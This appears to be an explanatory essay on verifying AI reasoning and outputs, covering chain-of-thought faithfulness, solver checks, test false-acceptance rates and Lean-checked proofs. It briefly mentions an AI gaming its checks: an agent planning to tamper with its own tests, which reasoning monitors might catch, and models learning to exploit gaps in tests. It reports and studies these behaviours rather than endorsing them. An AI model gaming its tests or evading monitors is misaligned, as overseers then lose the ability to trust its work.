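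Log length was also an unreliable sign of difficulty. The model trained on loop-free mazes wrote longer logs for loop-free mazes that needed a longer A* search, but this relationship disappeared on random-wall mazes.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, found a similar mismatch between reasoning and answers in question answering. One question asked where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was employed at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The relevant fact was that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A small model trained on deliberately incorrect reasoning cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, but still correctly named the museum as its answer. Across the test problems, correct reasoning led to a correct answer only 28 per cent of the time, and training on incorrect reasoning did not consistently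 reduce accuracy.

These experiments show that writing out reasoning can make a model more accurate even when the meaning of the reasoning isn't responsible. They are weaker evidence about models that learned from meaningful text. A model trained on irrelevant logs had no chance to learn to use relevant ones. The models trained on correct logs nearly always wrote valid ones when they found the route through familiar loop-free mazes. Kambhampati suggests in Quanta Magazine that the text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Kambhampati and colleagues consider it dangerous to call such text "thinking", because the name implies that the text shows users how the model works.

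### When a model has to write things down

People who want to monitor models through their chains of thought reply that a model has to do some of its work in the text when a task needs enough consecutive operations. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform one after another. To go beyond that limit, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Following a hint about a multiple-choice question doesn't require this, so a model that doesn't mention hints may still write informative reasoning on harder problems.

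The reply also relies on *monitorability*, a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A model's reasoning is monitorable if a reader, often another program, can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes. One revealing passage can be enough to catch an agent planning to tamper with its own tests, even without a full account of the computation. Wang, who thinks that most reasoning happens in a model's internal states, accepts this point within limits. He cites evidence that chains of thought are easier to monitor when the harmful behaviour requires complex step-by-step computation, and harder to monitor when the model can write a justification afterwards.

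However, Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Text that a model needs may therefore mean nothing to a reader. But Wang notes that the dots preserved much of the benefit only on some tasks. They let a model do more computation, but because every dot is the same, they can't carry the result of one step into the next as a written number can.

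Wang argues that a decisive experiment would change the meaning of the visible reasoning while keeping the amount of computation the same. Altering a few digits in a step comes fairly close, and the results support both sides. Zhao, Sun and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and scored each step by how much its content affected the answer. Most steps scored near zero, but 2.3 per cent scored above 0.7, a large effect, and these were scattered among the rest. A monitor that reads all the reasoning might still catch a revealing passage, but a person can't assume that a particular sentence influenced the answer.

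As of 2026, outsiders often have no original text to test, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem in geometry in May 2026, the company released what it called a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, which two experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model. Mathematicians can check whether the argument in such a summary is valid, but they can't tell from it whether the original text was faithful.

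Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a human would. He also dismissed some critical results from Apple researchers as the product of a training quirk in now-obsolete models. Researchers on both sides accept that findings about small open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones. This is a fair objection to generalising from the maze experiments, but it has less force against the step experiments, which covered models of up to 1.1 trillion weights.

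### One step through a logic solver

Validity can be checked without knowing what produced an answer, and several teams have tried to automate the check for ordinary prose. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, translate each step of a chain of thought into a logical formula and pass it to a solver, a program that determines whether a formula follows from others, contradicts them, or does neither. In their main example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document states that children qualify for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with their parent, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. The second step of the model's argument is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". The method handles it as follows:

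1. A language model tries to translate the step with the vocabulary it already has, which covers birth years and who lives with whom, but not ages. It fails, adds a function for a person's age in a given year, and tries again. The result is age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18.
2. The solver finds that this formula neither follows from the earlier ones nor contradicts them. The name "age" means nothing to the solver, and no formula yet connects ages with birth years.
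3. The language model proposes a common-sense premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. In symbols, for every person *x* and year *y*, age(*x*, *y*) ≤ *y* − birthYear(*x*).
4. The solver confirms that the step now follows, since 2023 − 2005 = 18.

A chain of thought passes only if every step does. Otherwise, the method reports which steps it couldn't translate, which contradict earlier formulas, and which lack support.

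Feng and colleagues make a small logical error in discussing the example. They write that if the step had been "Charlie is at most 15", the common-sense premise would contradict it. But if Charlie is at most 15, he is also at most 18, so the formulas are compatible and the solver would only label the step unsupported. To get a contradiction, the translator would also have to state that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023. Any reader would assume this, but the solver can use only the premises it is given.

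A mistranslation can also make a bad argument pass. If the language model rendered "under 21" as "at most 21", the solver would correctly deduce that a 21-year-old living with a parent qualifies, and no later check by the solver would reveal the mistake. AI translations of mathematics for proof checkers carry the same risk. A language model searching for premises to support a step may also supply false ones. Feng and colleagues had a language model judge the premises, and it found between 84 and 96 per cent of them acceptable, depending on the dataset and the kind of premise, though its judgements can also be wrong.

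They tested the method on logic puzzles, tax law and biomedical questions. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the other three.

| Questions | Right answers overall | Chains that passed | Right answers among passed chains | Pass rate when the answer was right | Pass rate when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.8 | 45.2 | 94.1 | 56 | 11 |
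| Tax law | 80.0 | 15.2 | 87.0 | 17 | 10 |
| Biomedical | 81.4 | 25.3 | 84.3 | 26 | 21 |

Passing the solver's check is good evidence that an answer is right on the logic puzzles, but hardly any evidence on the biomedical questions, where chains with wrong answers passed almost as often as chains with right ones. The solver may not have made a mistake in passing chains with wrong answers, since a valid argument from a false premise can lead to a wrong answer. Failing the check is also weak evidence that a biomedical answer is wrong, because about 80 per cent of the biomedical chains that failed still ended in the right answer.

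Feng and colleagues also gave the model the error reports and asked it to revise its reasoning. This mostly helped the model write arguments that could pass the checks. On the logic puzzles, the pass rate rose from 45 to 60 per cent, but the share of right answers fell slightly, from 75.8 to 74.1 per cent. On the other two datasets, pass rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points and accuracy by less than 2.

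### Explanations of code and blind execution

Programming languages have exact rules, so arguments about code should be easier to formalise. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked an AI agent to explain 20 real bugs in which a program used a variable before it had a value. A language model rewrote each explanation as a list of simple facts, for example that a variable has no value at one line and that its contents reach another line. A logic program then checked whether the bug followed from those facts.

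The agent explained each of the 20 bugs five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker confirmed only 18 of these, mainly because the translation left out facts in the explanations. Repeating the translation five times and pooling the facts raised the number to 36, with at least one confirmed explanation for 13 of the bugs. The checker confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations, so its confirmations were trustworthy in this small test, but it missed most of the valid ones.

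Sistla and colleagues also asked the agent whether 20 pairs of programs behaved identically. It was wrong about eight pairs, and the checker caught six of those errors. In one pair, both programs loop through a piece of text character by character. The first reads each character before checking that its position is within the text, while the second checks the position first. The agent called them equivalent, but the first can read memory outside the text if the loop starts too far along.

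Some of the checker's success came from caution. In another pair, the agent wrongly assumed that `has_value` and `IsEmpty` always gave opposite results. The checker rejected the agent's answer, but only because it treats functions with different names as unrelated, so it would have rejected the answer even if the assumption had been true. It also rejected three correct answers, including one about a program that expressed the same choice with two different kinds of statement.

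More importantly, the researchers checked whether an agent's conclusion follows from its claims about the code, but left checking whether those claims are true to future work. The mistaken argument that Java's `abs` never returns a negative number would therefore pass, because its conclusion follows from its claims, even though one claim is false for the lowest integer.

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) tests an explanation by trying to follow it. The model writes its reasoning as a list of operations, without intermediate results or the final answer. An executor that has not seen the problem has to work out the answer from the list alone. For a problem about pencils, the list might be "multiply 12 boxes by 8 pencils per box, then subtract the 20 pencils given away", and the executor should get 76.

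Among the problems that the model answered correctly, Yang found that the executor also got the right answer for 98 per cent of school mathematics problems, 95 per cent of competition problems and 39 per cent of questions that require facts from several documents. The last figure is low because the steps often don't contain the facts they rely on. On a set of varied reasoning puzzles, ordinary step-by-step prompting and a method that begins with a plan gave about equally many right answers, but the executor failed to recover 4 per cent of them from the ordinary steps and 54 per cent from the planned ones. The executor relies partly on a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to interpret the steps, and this model may have misread some steps or filled in gaps in others.

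Yang describes this as a test of faithfulness, but instructions can work even if the model didn't follow them. For example, a model that copied the teacher's answer about 91 could still write "divide 91 by 7 and see whether anything is left over", and the executor would reach the right conclusion.

### From a valid argument to a trusted answer

All three methods check the written argument, or at least a translation of it. Passing them supports the claim only if the premises are also true. Yang's comparison with known answers tests the claim directly, but users don't have those answers for new questions. None of the methods shows which computation produced an answer. Passing them is only indirect evidence about the model's dispositions, like any other record of its past work.

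Somebody still has to judge the premises, and people do this better with some formats than with others. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants solutions by GPT-5, some with a planted error, in six formats. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step reasoning helped them more to find errors. With the formats they preferred, they wrongly flagged correct reasoning more often, and they often had high trust but little willingness to check. Bhambri and colleagues found that the reasoning that produced the most accurate models in their experiments was the kind that people rated hardest to interpret.

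A designer can also build a system that computes the answer from the written argument. Wang describes systems in which a model writes structured steps and a solver calculates the answer from them. If a model writes the formula 12 × 8 − 20 and a calculator evaluates it, we know the formula produced the 76. We may still not know why the model wrote that formula, because a planted hint could have influenced its choice without leaving any trace in the formula.

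## What makes a check external, and how much an imperfect check is worth

A check is external if its verdict depends on the facts and not on the model's opinion. A calculator, for example, shows 76 for 12 × 8 − 20, whatever the model that wrote the formula expected. We can test whether a check is external by asking whether its verdict would stay the same if only the model's opinion were reversed, and whether it would change if only the facts did. Running `abs` on −2,147,483,648 passes both tests. A coin toss passes only the first, because its result doesn't depend on the facts.

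The value of a pass also depends on how often the check makes mistakes. Its *false-acceptance rate*, *f*, is the share of wrong claims it passes, and *c* is the share of correct claims it passes. A coin toss passes half of each, so its verdict carries no information. Both rates depend on the specification. Dafny's verifier passes almost no false claims about its own unlimited integers, but it would pass the false claim about Java's `abs` every time.

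### Borderline cases

A model that rereads its own answer and approves it has not performed an external check, because the same model produced both the answer and the verdict. A second copy of the model, acting as judge, has the same weights and therefore the same gaps in knowledge. If the training data rarely mentioned integer overflow, neither copy is likely to catch the error about `abs`. A model's output is partly random, so the copies can still disagree, and the judge may catch mistakes that occurred by chance. A model from another developer is more independent, though it was probably trained on much of the same public text.

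A calculator that a model calls is an external check on the arithmetic, but the model still decides which calculation to send and what to do with the result. If the problem is about 12 boxes of 6 pencils and the model sends 12 × 8, the calculator will correctly return 96, but the answer to the problem will still be wrong.

A web page is outside the model, but its independence depends on how its author produced the text. A page that shows the output of a Java program reports the result of an external check, even if a model typed the page. If a model wrote the page from memory, the page is just more unverified model output, which a search engine can then return as though it were evidence.

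### Models that correct themselves

Around 2023, several research teams reported that language models improved their answers when asked to review them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of these gains came from outside the models, because the experimenters had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the reviews as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran the reviews with and without this help, and the table gives the percentage of right answers.

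| Model and questions | First answer | After two unaided reviews | Reviews stopped at the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |

The GPT-4 results come from 200 questions of each kind, so its drop in mathematics is 13 questions. The wording of the request also mattered. GPT-4 Turbo lost at most 2.5 percentage points when the researchers asked it to verify its answer and explain.

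Even the gains in the last column could have come almost entirely from the information that an answer was wrong, which only the external check supplied, rather than from the model. The common-sense questions have five options, so random guessing among the remaining options would correct half of GPT-3.5's mistakes within two more tries. That alone would raise its score to about 88 per cent.

Having several copies of GPT-3.5 debate one another helped, but less than taking a majority vote. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0 per cent on the school mathematics problems, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2 per cent. Voting removes random errors, but if most copies make the same mistake, the majority answer will be wrong.

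Self-review can also lower accuracy because a model may reject its own correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) reports that models checking their own solutions accept some wrong ones and reject some correct ones. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours. When GPT-4 judged its own colourings, it sometimes rejected a correct one and ended with a wrong one, so it did worse than if it had kept its first attempt.

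These results come from models built before developers began rewarding long chains of thought for reaching correct answers. Models trained this way often reject an attempt and try again before they answer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was much better at producing plans than earlier models but was "still fallible and without guarantees". Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, report that models can sometimes verify answers that they could not have produced. It is therefore too strong to say that language models can't check themselves, particularly where checking an answer is easier than finding one.

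### A check inside a small model

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied how a reasoning model performs such a check. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on the number game Countdown, rewarding it for correct final answers and a fixed format. In one example, the model had to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40. It listed attempts such as "40 + 14 − 20 = 34 (not 28)" until it reached "40 × 14 / 20 = 28 (this works)".

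The researchers trained probes on the activations from just before the model wrote "this works" or "not". The probes predicted which it would write, usually with over 90 per cent accuracy. Adding a probe's direction to the activations could make the model write that it had a solution when it had none.

To find where this signal came from, the team examined the model's *attention heads*, the parts that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model reached a correct answer, 33 of its 576 heads directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. When the team switched off just three of these heads, the model almost always marked a correct solution as wrong and kept searching.

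Self-verification in this model includes a real comparison with a number the user supplied, but the comparison relies on the model's own arithmetic. If the model miscalculated 40 + 14 − 20 as 28, comparing 28 with the target would not reveal the mistake, whereas a calculator would. The internal check can also fail along with the rest of the model, as the probe-direction experiment showed.

Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. In a general reasoning model with 14 billion weights, they had to switch off 351 of 1,920 attention heads, and even then the model usually corrected itself. In one example, it first labelled a right answer as wrong, then wrote that 68 − 11 + 5 is 62 "so that works". Most questions also don't state the target in the prompt. For example, a model that checks whether Java's `abs` can return a negative number has to rely on what it has learned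 about Java.

### Guessing plans and testing them

Kambhampati and colleagues propose leaving the guessing to the model and the verdict to other software. They call this arrangement *LLM-Modulo*. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested it on travel plans and appointments. The loop works as follows:

1. A program turns the problem into a prompt, with instructions and examples of the required format.
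2. The language model proposes a plan.
3. A format critic checks whether software can read the plan.
4. Other critics test it against the constraints, for example whether the necessary flights exist and whether the traveller spends the right number of days in each city.
5. If any critic objects, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt that includes the failed plan, and the model tries again.
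6. If every critic approves, the system returns the plan. After ten unsuccessful rounds, it stops without one.

The table shows the percentage of problems that two models solved alone and in the loop.

| Problems | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed travel itineraries | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
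| Meetings with friends | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Appointments in shared calendars | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

The loop raised every score, but the change in how the system fails matters more. GPT-4o alone produced a wrong itinerary for more than nine in ten requests, and nothing in the output distinguished the correct ones. In the loop, it found no acceptable itinerary for about three-quarters of the requests, and the user learned this instead of receiving a bad plan.

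A critic can't make a model propose good plans just by rejecting bad ones. On the 200 hardest trips, with ten cities each, the loop raised GPT-4o's number of correct plans only from zero to six. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a similar limit in Blocks World, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from an established plan checker, performance reached 82 per cent. When the researchers renamed the actions and objects to disguise the puzzles, it reached only about 10 per cent. The checker was just as reliable on the disguised puzzles, but the model rarely proposed a workable plan for them. Using a model that proposes better plans helps. With o1-preview, the loop solved 98.2 per cent of a harder set of ordinary Blocks World puzzles within seven rounds.

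Gundawar and colleagues write that every plan the system returns is guaranteed correct, which can only mean correct according to the critics. In the meeting problems, the goal is to meet as many friends as possible, but as they describe it, the only critic besides the format check tests whether each meeting is feasible. A plan to meet two friends when there was time for five would pass.

Models can also help write the critics. After small corrections, critics that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for these tasks performed as well as the existing ones. Such a critic is an external check when it runs, because its verdict doesn't depend on what the model concludes about the plan. But its specification still needs outside review, because a model produced it. Kambhampati and colleagues have human experts do this once for each kind of problem instead of once for each plan.

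*SokoBench* (2026) uses the name LLM-Modulo for a different design. The model translates Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, into a formal planning language, and a conventional planner finds the solution. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately avoided this design because planners can handle only some kinds of problem. The model may also mistranslate the puzzle, and the system checks only whether the translation is well formed. The system was considerably slower than letting the model reason alone.

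*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that external critics may be unnecessary, because its prompting method can surpass earlier results that relied on them. A sufficiently good model might solve more problems alone than a weaker one does with an external critic. But a high average score doesn't establish whether a particular plan is right, which is what a user with a single plan needs to know.

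### From error rates to trust

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's claims is right before anyone checks them. The check accepts the right ones at rate *c* and the wrong ones at rate *f*, so the probability that an accepted claim is right is:

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A check might accept every right claim and one in a thousand wrong ones. If 1 per cent of a million claims are right, it accepts all 10,000 of those and about 990 wrong ones, so an accepted claim is right 91 per cent of the time. If only one claim in 10,000 is right, the same check accepts 100 right claims and about 1,000 wrong ones, so an accepted claim is right only 9 per cent of the time.

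A pass multiplies the odds that a claim is right by *c*/*f*, which is 1,000 here. How far to trust an accepted claim therefore depends on how likely it was to be right before the check, as well as on the check's error rates. If an AI system generates thousands of speculative claims for every good one, a claim that passes is less likely to be right, even if nobody has changed the check.

A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of accepted claims that are right from 9 per cent to 99 per cent if its errors were independent of the first one's. It would accept all 100 right claims and only about one of the 1,000 wrong ones that the first check let through. But if it shared most of the first check's flaws and accepted 900 of those wrong claims, only 10 per cent of the accepted claims would be right. Two sets of software tests written from the same misunderstanding of a customer's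 request would share flaws in this way, as would two copies of a model acting as judges.

If a check never accepts a wrong claim, wrongly rejecting right ones, which lowers *c*, only causes delay, because a system can keep generating candidates until one passes. For any other check, trust in an accepted claim depends on the ratio of *c* to *f*, so halving *c* reduces that trust exactly as much as doubling *f*.

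### What software tests let through

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured these effects for software tests. They used two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had added much more thorough tests. They had models write at least 50 programs per task, kept those that passed the original tests, and then ran the thorough tests on those programs.

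On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also dropped everything after the decimal point, so 2.5 became 2. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. Other accepted programs failed on an empty list or took too long with large inputs.

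The thorough tests also had faults. On 28 MBPP tasks, they rejected every program that had passed the original tests, mainly because the checking code could not handle large numbers. Stroebl and colleagues excluded these tasks, along with 43 others across both collections on which the original tests had rejected programs that passed the thorough ones. Their finding that the original tests accepted every correct program is therefore partly a result of excluding those 43 tasks. Any measured false-acceptance rate also depends on the stricter check used to measure it, so if the thorough tests missed errors too, the true rate is higher.

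Stroebl and colleagues classed 58 per cent of the HumanEval tasks as easy for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the rest as hard. On average, the model got 87 per cent of its attempts right on the easy tasks and 13 per cent on the hard ones. About a quarter of the wrong programs passed the tests. By the formula, a program that passes the tests is right 96 per cent of the time on an easy task and 37 per cent of the time on a hard one.

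A user who doesn't know which tasks are hard can still use the number of attempts to judge how likely an accepted program is to be right. On these figures, a program that passes on the first attempt is right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent on the second and 42 per cent on the third. The rate falls because the tasks that still have no accepted program are increasingly likely to be hard ones, not because the model gets worse with each attempt.

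Unlimited attempts would therefore not make the model reliable. Its first program is right 56 per cent of the time without any tests. If it retried every task until a program passed the tests, 72 per cent of its final programs would be right, and more computing would not raise that figure. A model that got 80 per cent right on its first attempt would always be better. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern among real models, several of which could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of tries.

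They also found that accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. They suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. The formula gives a simpler explanation for at least part of the effect. If the tests pass a quarter of wrong programs regardless of which model wrote them, an accepted program is right 97 per cent of the time when the model's success rate is 90 per cent, and 63 per cent of the time when it is 30 per cent.

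The best number of attempts depends on how harmful mistakes are. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong accepted program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best policy for each of the four models they examined was to stop after at most five attempts. In their mathematical version, if the harm was ten times the benefit, the best policy for almost all of the models was not to use them.

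Software can run tests like these in seconds, so developers also use them to train models. This training may teach a model to find the programs that a test wrongly accepts, which would raise *f* for that model's output.

### Documents and tools as evidence

Many commercial chatbots attach documents to their answers. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. According to Communications of the ACM, the software represents passages as lists of numbers and looks for those closest to the question. When several passages are close together, it may not return the right one.

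A reader can check in a few minutes, without relying on the model, whether a cited document exists and supports the claim. This doesn't show whether the document is accurate, which depends on how its author got the information. The Java documentation is good evidence about `abs`, but a tutorial that repeats the common mistake would support the model's wrong answer.

The model may also have ignored the document and answered from memory. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (Monea, Peyrard and colleagues) tested this with thousands of passages that contradict well-known facts, such as one describing iOS 8 as a Nintendo product. Because the passages are false, the answers show which source the model used. When told to rely only on the passage, the small model Mistral 7B gave the passage's answer 92 per cent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 28 per cent. Without that instruction, the figures were 90 and 1 per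 cent.

These models date from 2023. Ignoring a claim that Nintendo makes iOS is often sensible, but when a company changed its refund policy last week, the passages it supplies also contradict what a model learned. A model that relies on what it learned instead would give customers the old policy with a link to the new one.

An internal readout can help show whether a model is answering from the passage it was given or from what it had already learned. Monea and colleagues could predict this with 92.8 per cent accuracy for two small models, using only the models' internal computation. When the passage agrees with what the model had learned, you can't tell from the passage or the answer which one the model used. A reader doesn't need to know that to check the refund policy, but a developer might use it to find out why the system keeps giving customers outdated answers.

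Kawada and Kellis studied the opposite failure, in which a model accepts wrong evidence. In their example, a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator returns 137. They describe the model's response with a formula that starts from the probabilities the model gave each answer before it saw the calculator's result:

new odds of the supplied answer = (old odds)^*w* × strength of the evidence

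A model that followed the rules of probability would have *w* = 1, giving its earlier view full weight. On arithmetic problems, measured values of *w* were between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model initially considers 127 ten times as likely as 137, and the calculator's result multiplies the odds of 137 by 20. The model would end up favouring 137 by 2 to 1 with *w* = 1, and by about 8 to 1 with *w* = 0.4.

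The formula also implies that a wrong answer is more persuasive when the model already found it plausible. In tests on twelve models, Kawada and Kellis found that models accepted errors typical of themselves more readily than errors typical of other sources. A web page that the same model wrote from memory is therefore an especially bad source for the model, since any mistakes on the page are likely to be ones it would make itself.

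Models also accepted answers that they could tell were wrong. The researchers asked them separately to judge a proposed answer and to solve the problem with that answer supplied. In logic problems where an answer had to satisfy a list of conditions, models that had correctly rejected an answer still adopted it 93 to 100 per cent of the time, and in some scientific problems they did so up to 99.4 per cent of the time. For one Llama model, the researchers could read its verdict on the supplied answer from a direction in its activations, but changing the activations along that direction had almost no effect on its answer. The same kind of change did affect a Gemma model's answers.

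So a model may still accept bad evidence even when a readout shows that it has detected the problem. A tool call also does not guarantee that the final answer rests on an external check, because the model may send the tool the wrong sum or adopt a result it could have recognised as wrong. Readers can avoid some of these problems by looking at the raw tool output, which Eigner and colleagues' system stores for this purpose.

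### Experiments

A document about the physical world is only as reliable as the observations behind it. A new claim may have no observations behind it yet, in which case someone has to make a measurement. Like a single run of `abs`, one careful measurement can refute a universal claim but rarely establish one.

Measurements also have error rates. Suppose a model proposes 10,000 chemical compounds that might stop a bacterium from growing, and ten of them do. A laboratory test passes 80 per cent of the compounds that work and 5 per cent of those that don't. The laboratory retests whatever passes, with independent errors each time. On average, the results would be as follows.

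| Tests passed | Working compounds left | Useless compounds left | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| One | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Two | 6.4 | 25 | 20% |
| Three | 5.1 | 1.2 | 80% |

The test is reasonable, but a single positive result is almost worthless. Three rounds of testing make the list useful, but they also discard about half of the compounds that work. Testing would take three months if each round takes a month, while a model might write the proposals in a day. Repeating the test would hardly help if the same contaminated equipment produced the false results in every round.

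The specification also matters, because a compound that stops a bacterium in a dish may not cure an infected patient, and finding out whether it does requires a clinical trial. More computing power can't shorten every part of such a trial, since doctors have to wait five years to learn how many patients are alive after five years.

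## Machine-checked proofs

Once someone has written a proof in a formal language, a computer can check it, often in minutes, and good checkers accept almost no wrong proofs. Such checkers became more necessary as proofs grew too long to referee. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way a greengrocer piles oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that after four years of review, the twelve referees said they were only 99 per cent sure the proof was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check it, which took from 2003 to 2014.

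### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura started the Lean project in 2013 and released a program for writing and checking proofs two years later. Lean is now also a programming language. *microlean macrolean*, a report on an MIT course site, summarises the correspondence between logic and programming that Lean relies on. A statement corresponds to a *type*, the kind of label a programming language uses to distinguish numbers from text. A proof of the statement corresponds to a program that produces something of that type.

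In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of an "if … then" statement is a function that turns any proof of the first part into a proof of the second. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is therefore a function that takes a pair and swaps its members. It can be written as `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, where `h` is the pair. Such an expression is called a *proof term*. If the author forgot to swap the members, the function would return a proof of "A and B" instead of "B and A", and Lean would reject it because the types differ. A proof about all whole numbers is also a function, which takes any number and returns a proof for that number, so a short text can cover infinitely many cases.

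People rarely write proof terms by hand. They write commands such as "simplify this", which the *elaborator*, a large and extensible part of Lean, turns into a term. The *kernel*, a much smaller program, then checks the term step by step. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who knows nothing about the business and only checks whether the accounts add up. Every term must pass this check, even if the elaborator has bugs or a language model guessed the proof.

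Proofs also need starting assumptions, and ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as the same object. The third, a version of the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick a member from any nonempty collection. Users can add other axioms, including false ones, or skip a proof with the command `sorry`. A single false axiom can be enough to prove every statement, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells users to run a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem. If the list includes an axiom the user added or the marker that `sorry` leaves, the proof is incomplete.

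The same guidelines warn that a valid proof may not prove the intended statement. Anyone can name a complicated statement `TheRiemannHypothesis` even if it is not the Riemann Hypothesis. Lean's syntax is flexible enough that someone could redefine the natural numbers and then prove a statement that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Seventeen million lines

Those warnings became important on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician mentioned earlier, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, his employer's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part 1/2. These zeros help mathematicians estimate how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*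 (2026) gives the proof's size as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

Alpöge published a four-page note with it instead of a paper. He built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar result in a simpler setting but depends on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute and Claude worked out crucial parts of the rest. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he said he was not yet expert in those parts and that his own account of them "might make zero sense".

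Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone says Lean has verified. The Lean community and the contributors to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, worked through the questions in a day. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, reprinted their joint statement of 21 November in full.

The first question is whether the formal statement is the right one. Alpöge's proof uses an existing Mathlib definition that he did not write. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that for every complex number *s* other than 1, if the zeta function is zero at *s* and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires functions to return something everywhere. The definition fits on one line, though it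 relies on Mathlib's definitions of the zeta function and the complex numbers. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof appeared. Their project also used the same body of definitions to prove a known theorem about primes, which is some evidence that the definitions are correct.

Next, the code has to compile, meaning Lean can process every file without an error. Dozens of people reported that it did and that they got the same file of raw proof terms. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files, and an isolated rebuild at MIT matched the original byte for byte. The result therefore does not depend on Alpöge's computer.

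The third test was whether the code proves that particular statement. Volunteers wrote a new file that contained only the Riemann Hypothesis and imported only Mathlib, so that nothing in the 17 million lines could alter its meaning. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found them identical. Sutherland made the same kind of comparison for five statements, some of them about the generalised hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. He also checked whether the proof could yield other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good test of the definition because an accidental error in it would probably have broken some of the equivalences.

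Finally, the proof has to be valid and not exploit a flaw in Lean. Lean's official kernel accepted the raw proof terms, as did other checkers that third parties had written in different programming languages. Of these, nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 parallel threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes. The proof relies only on the three standard axioms.

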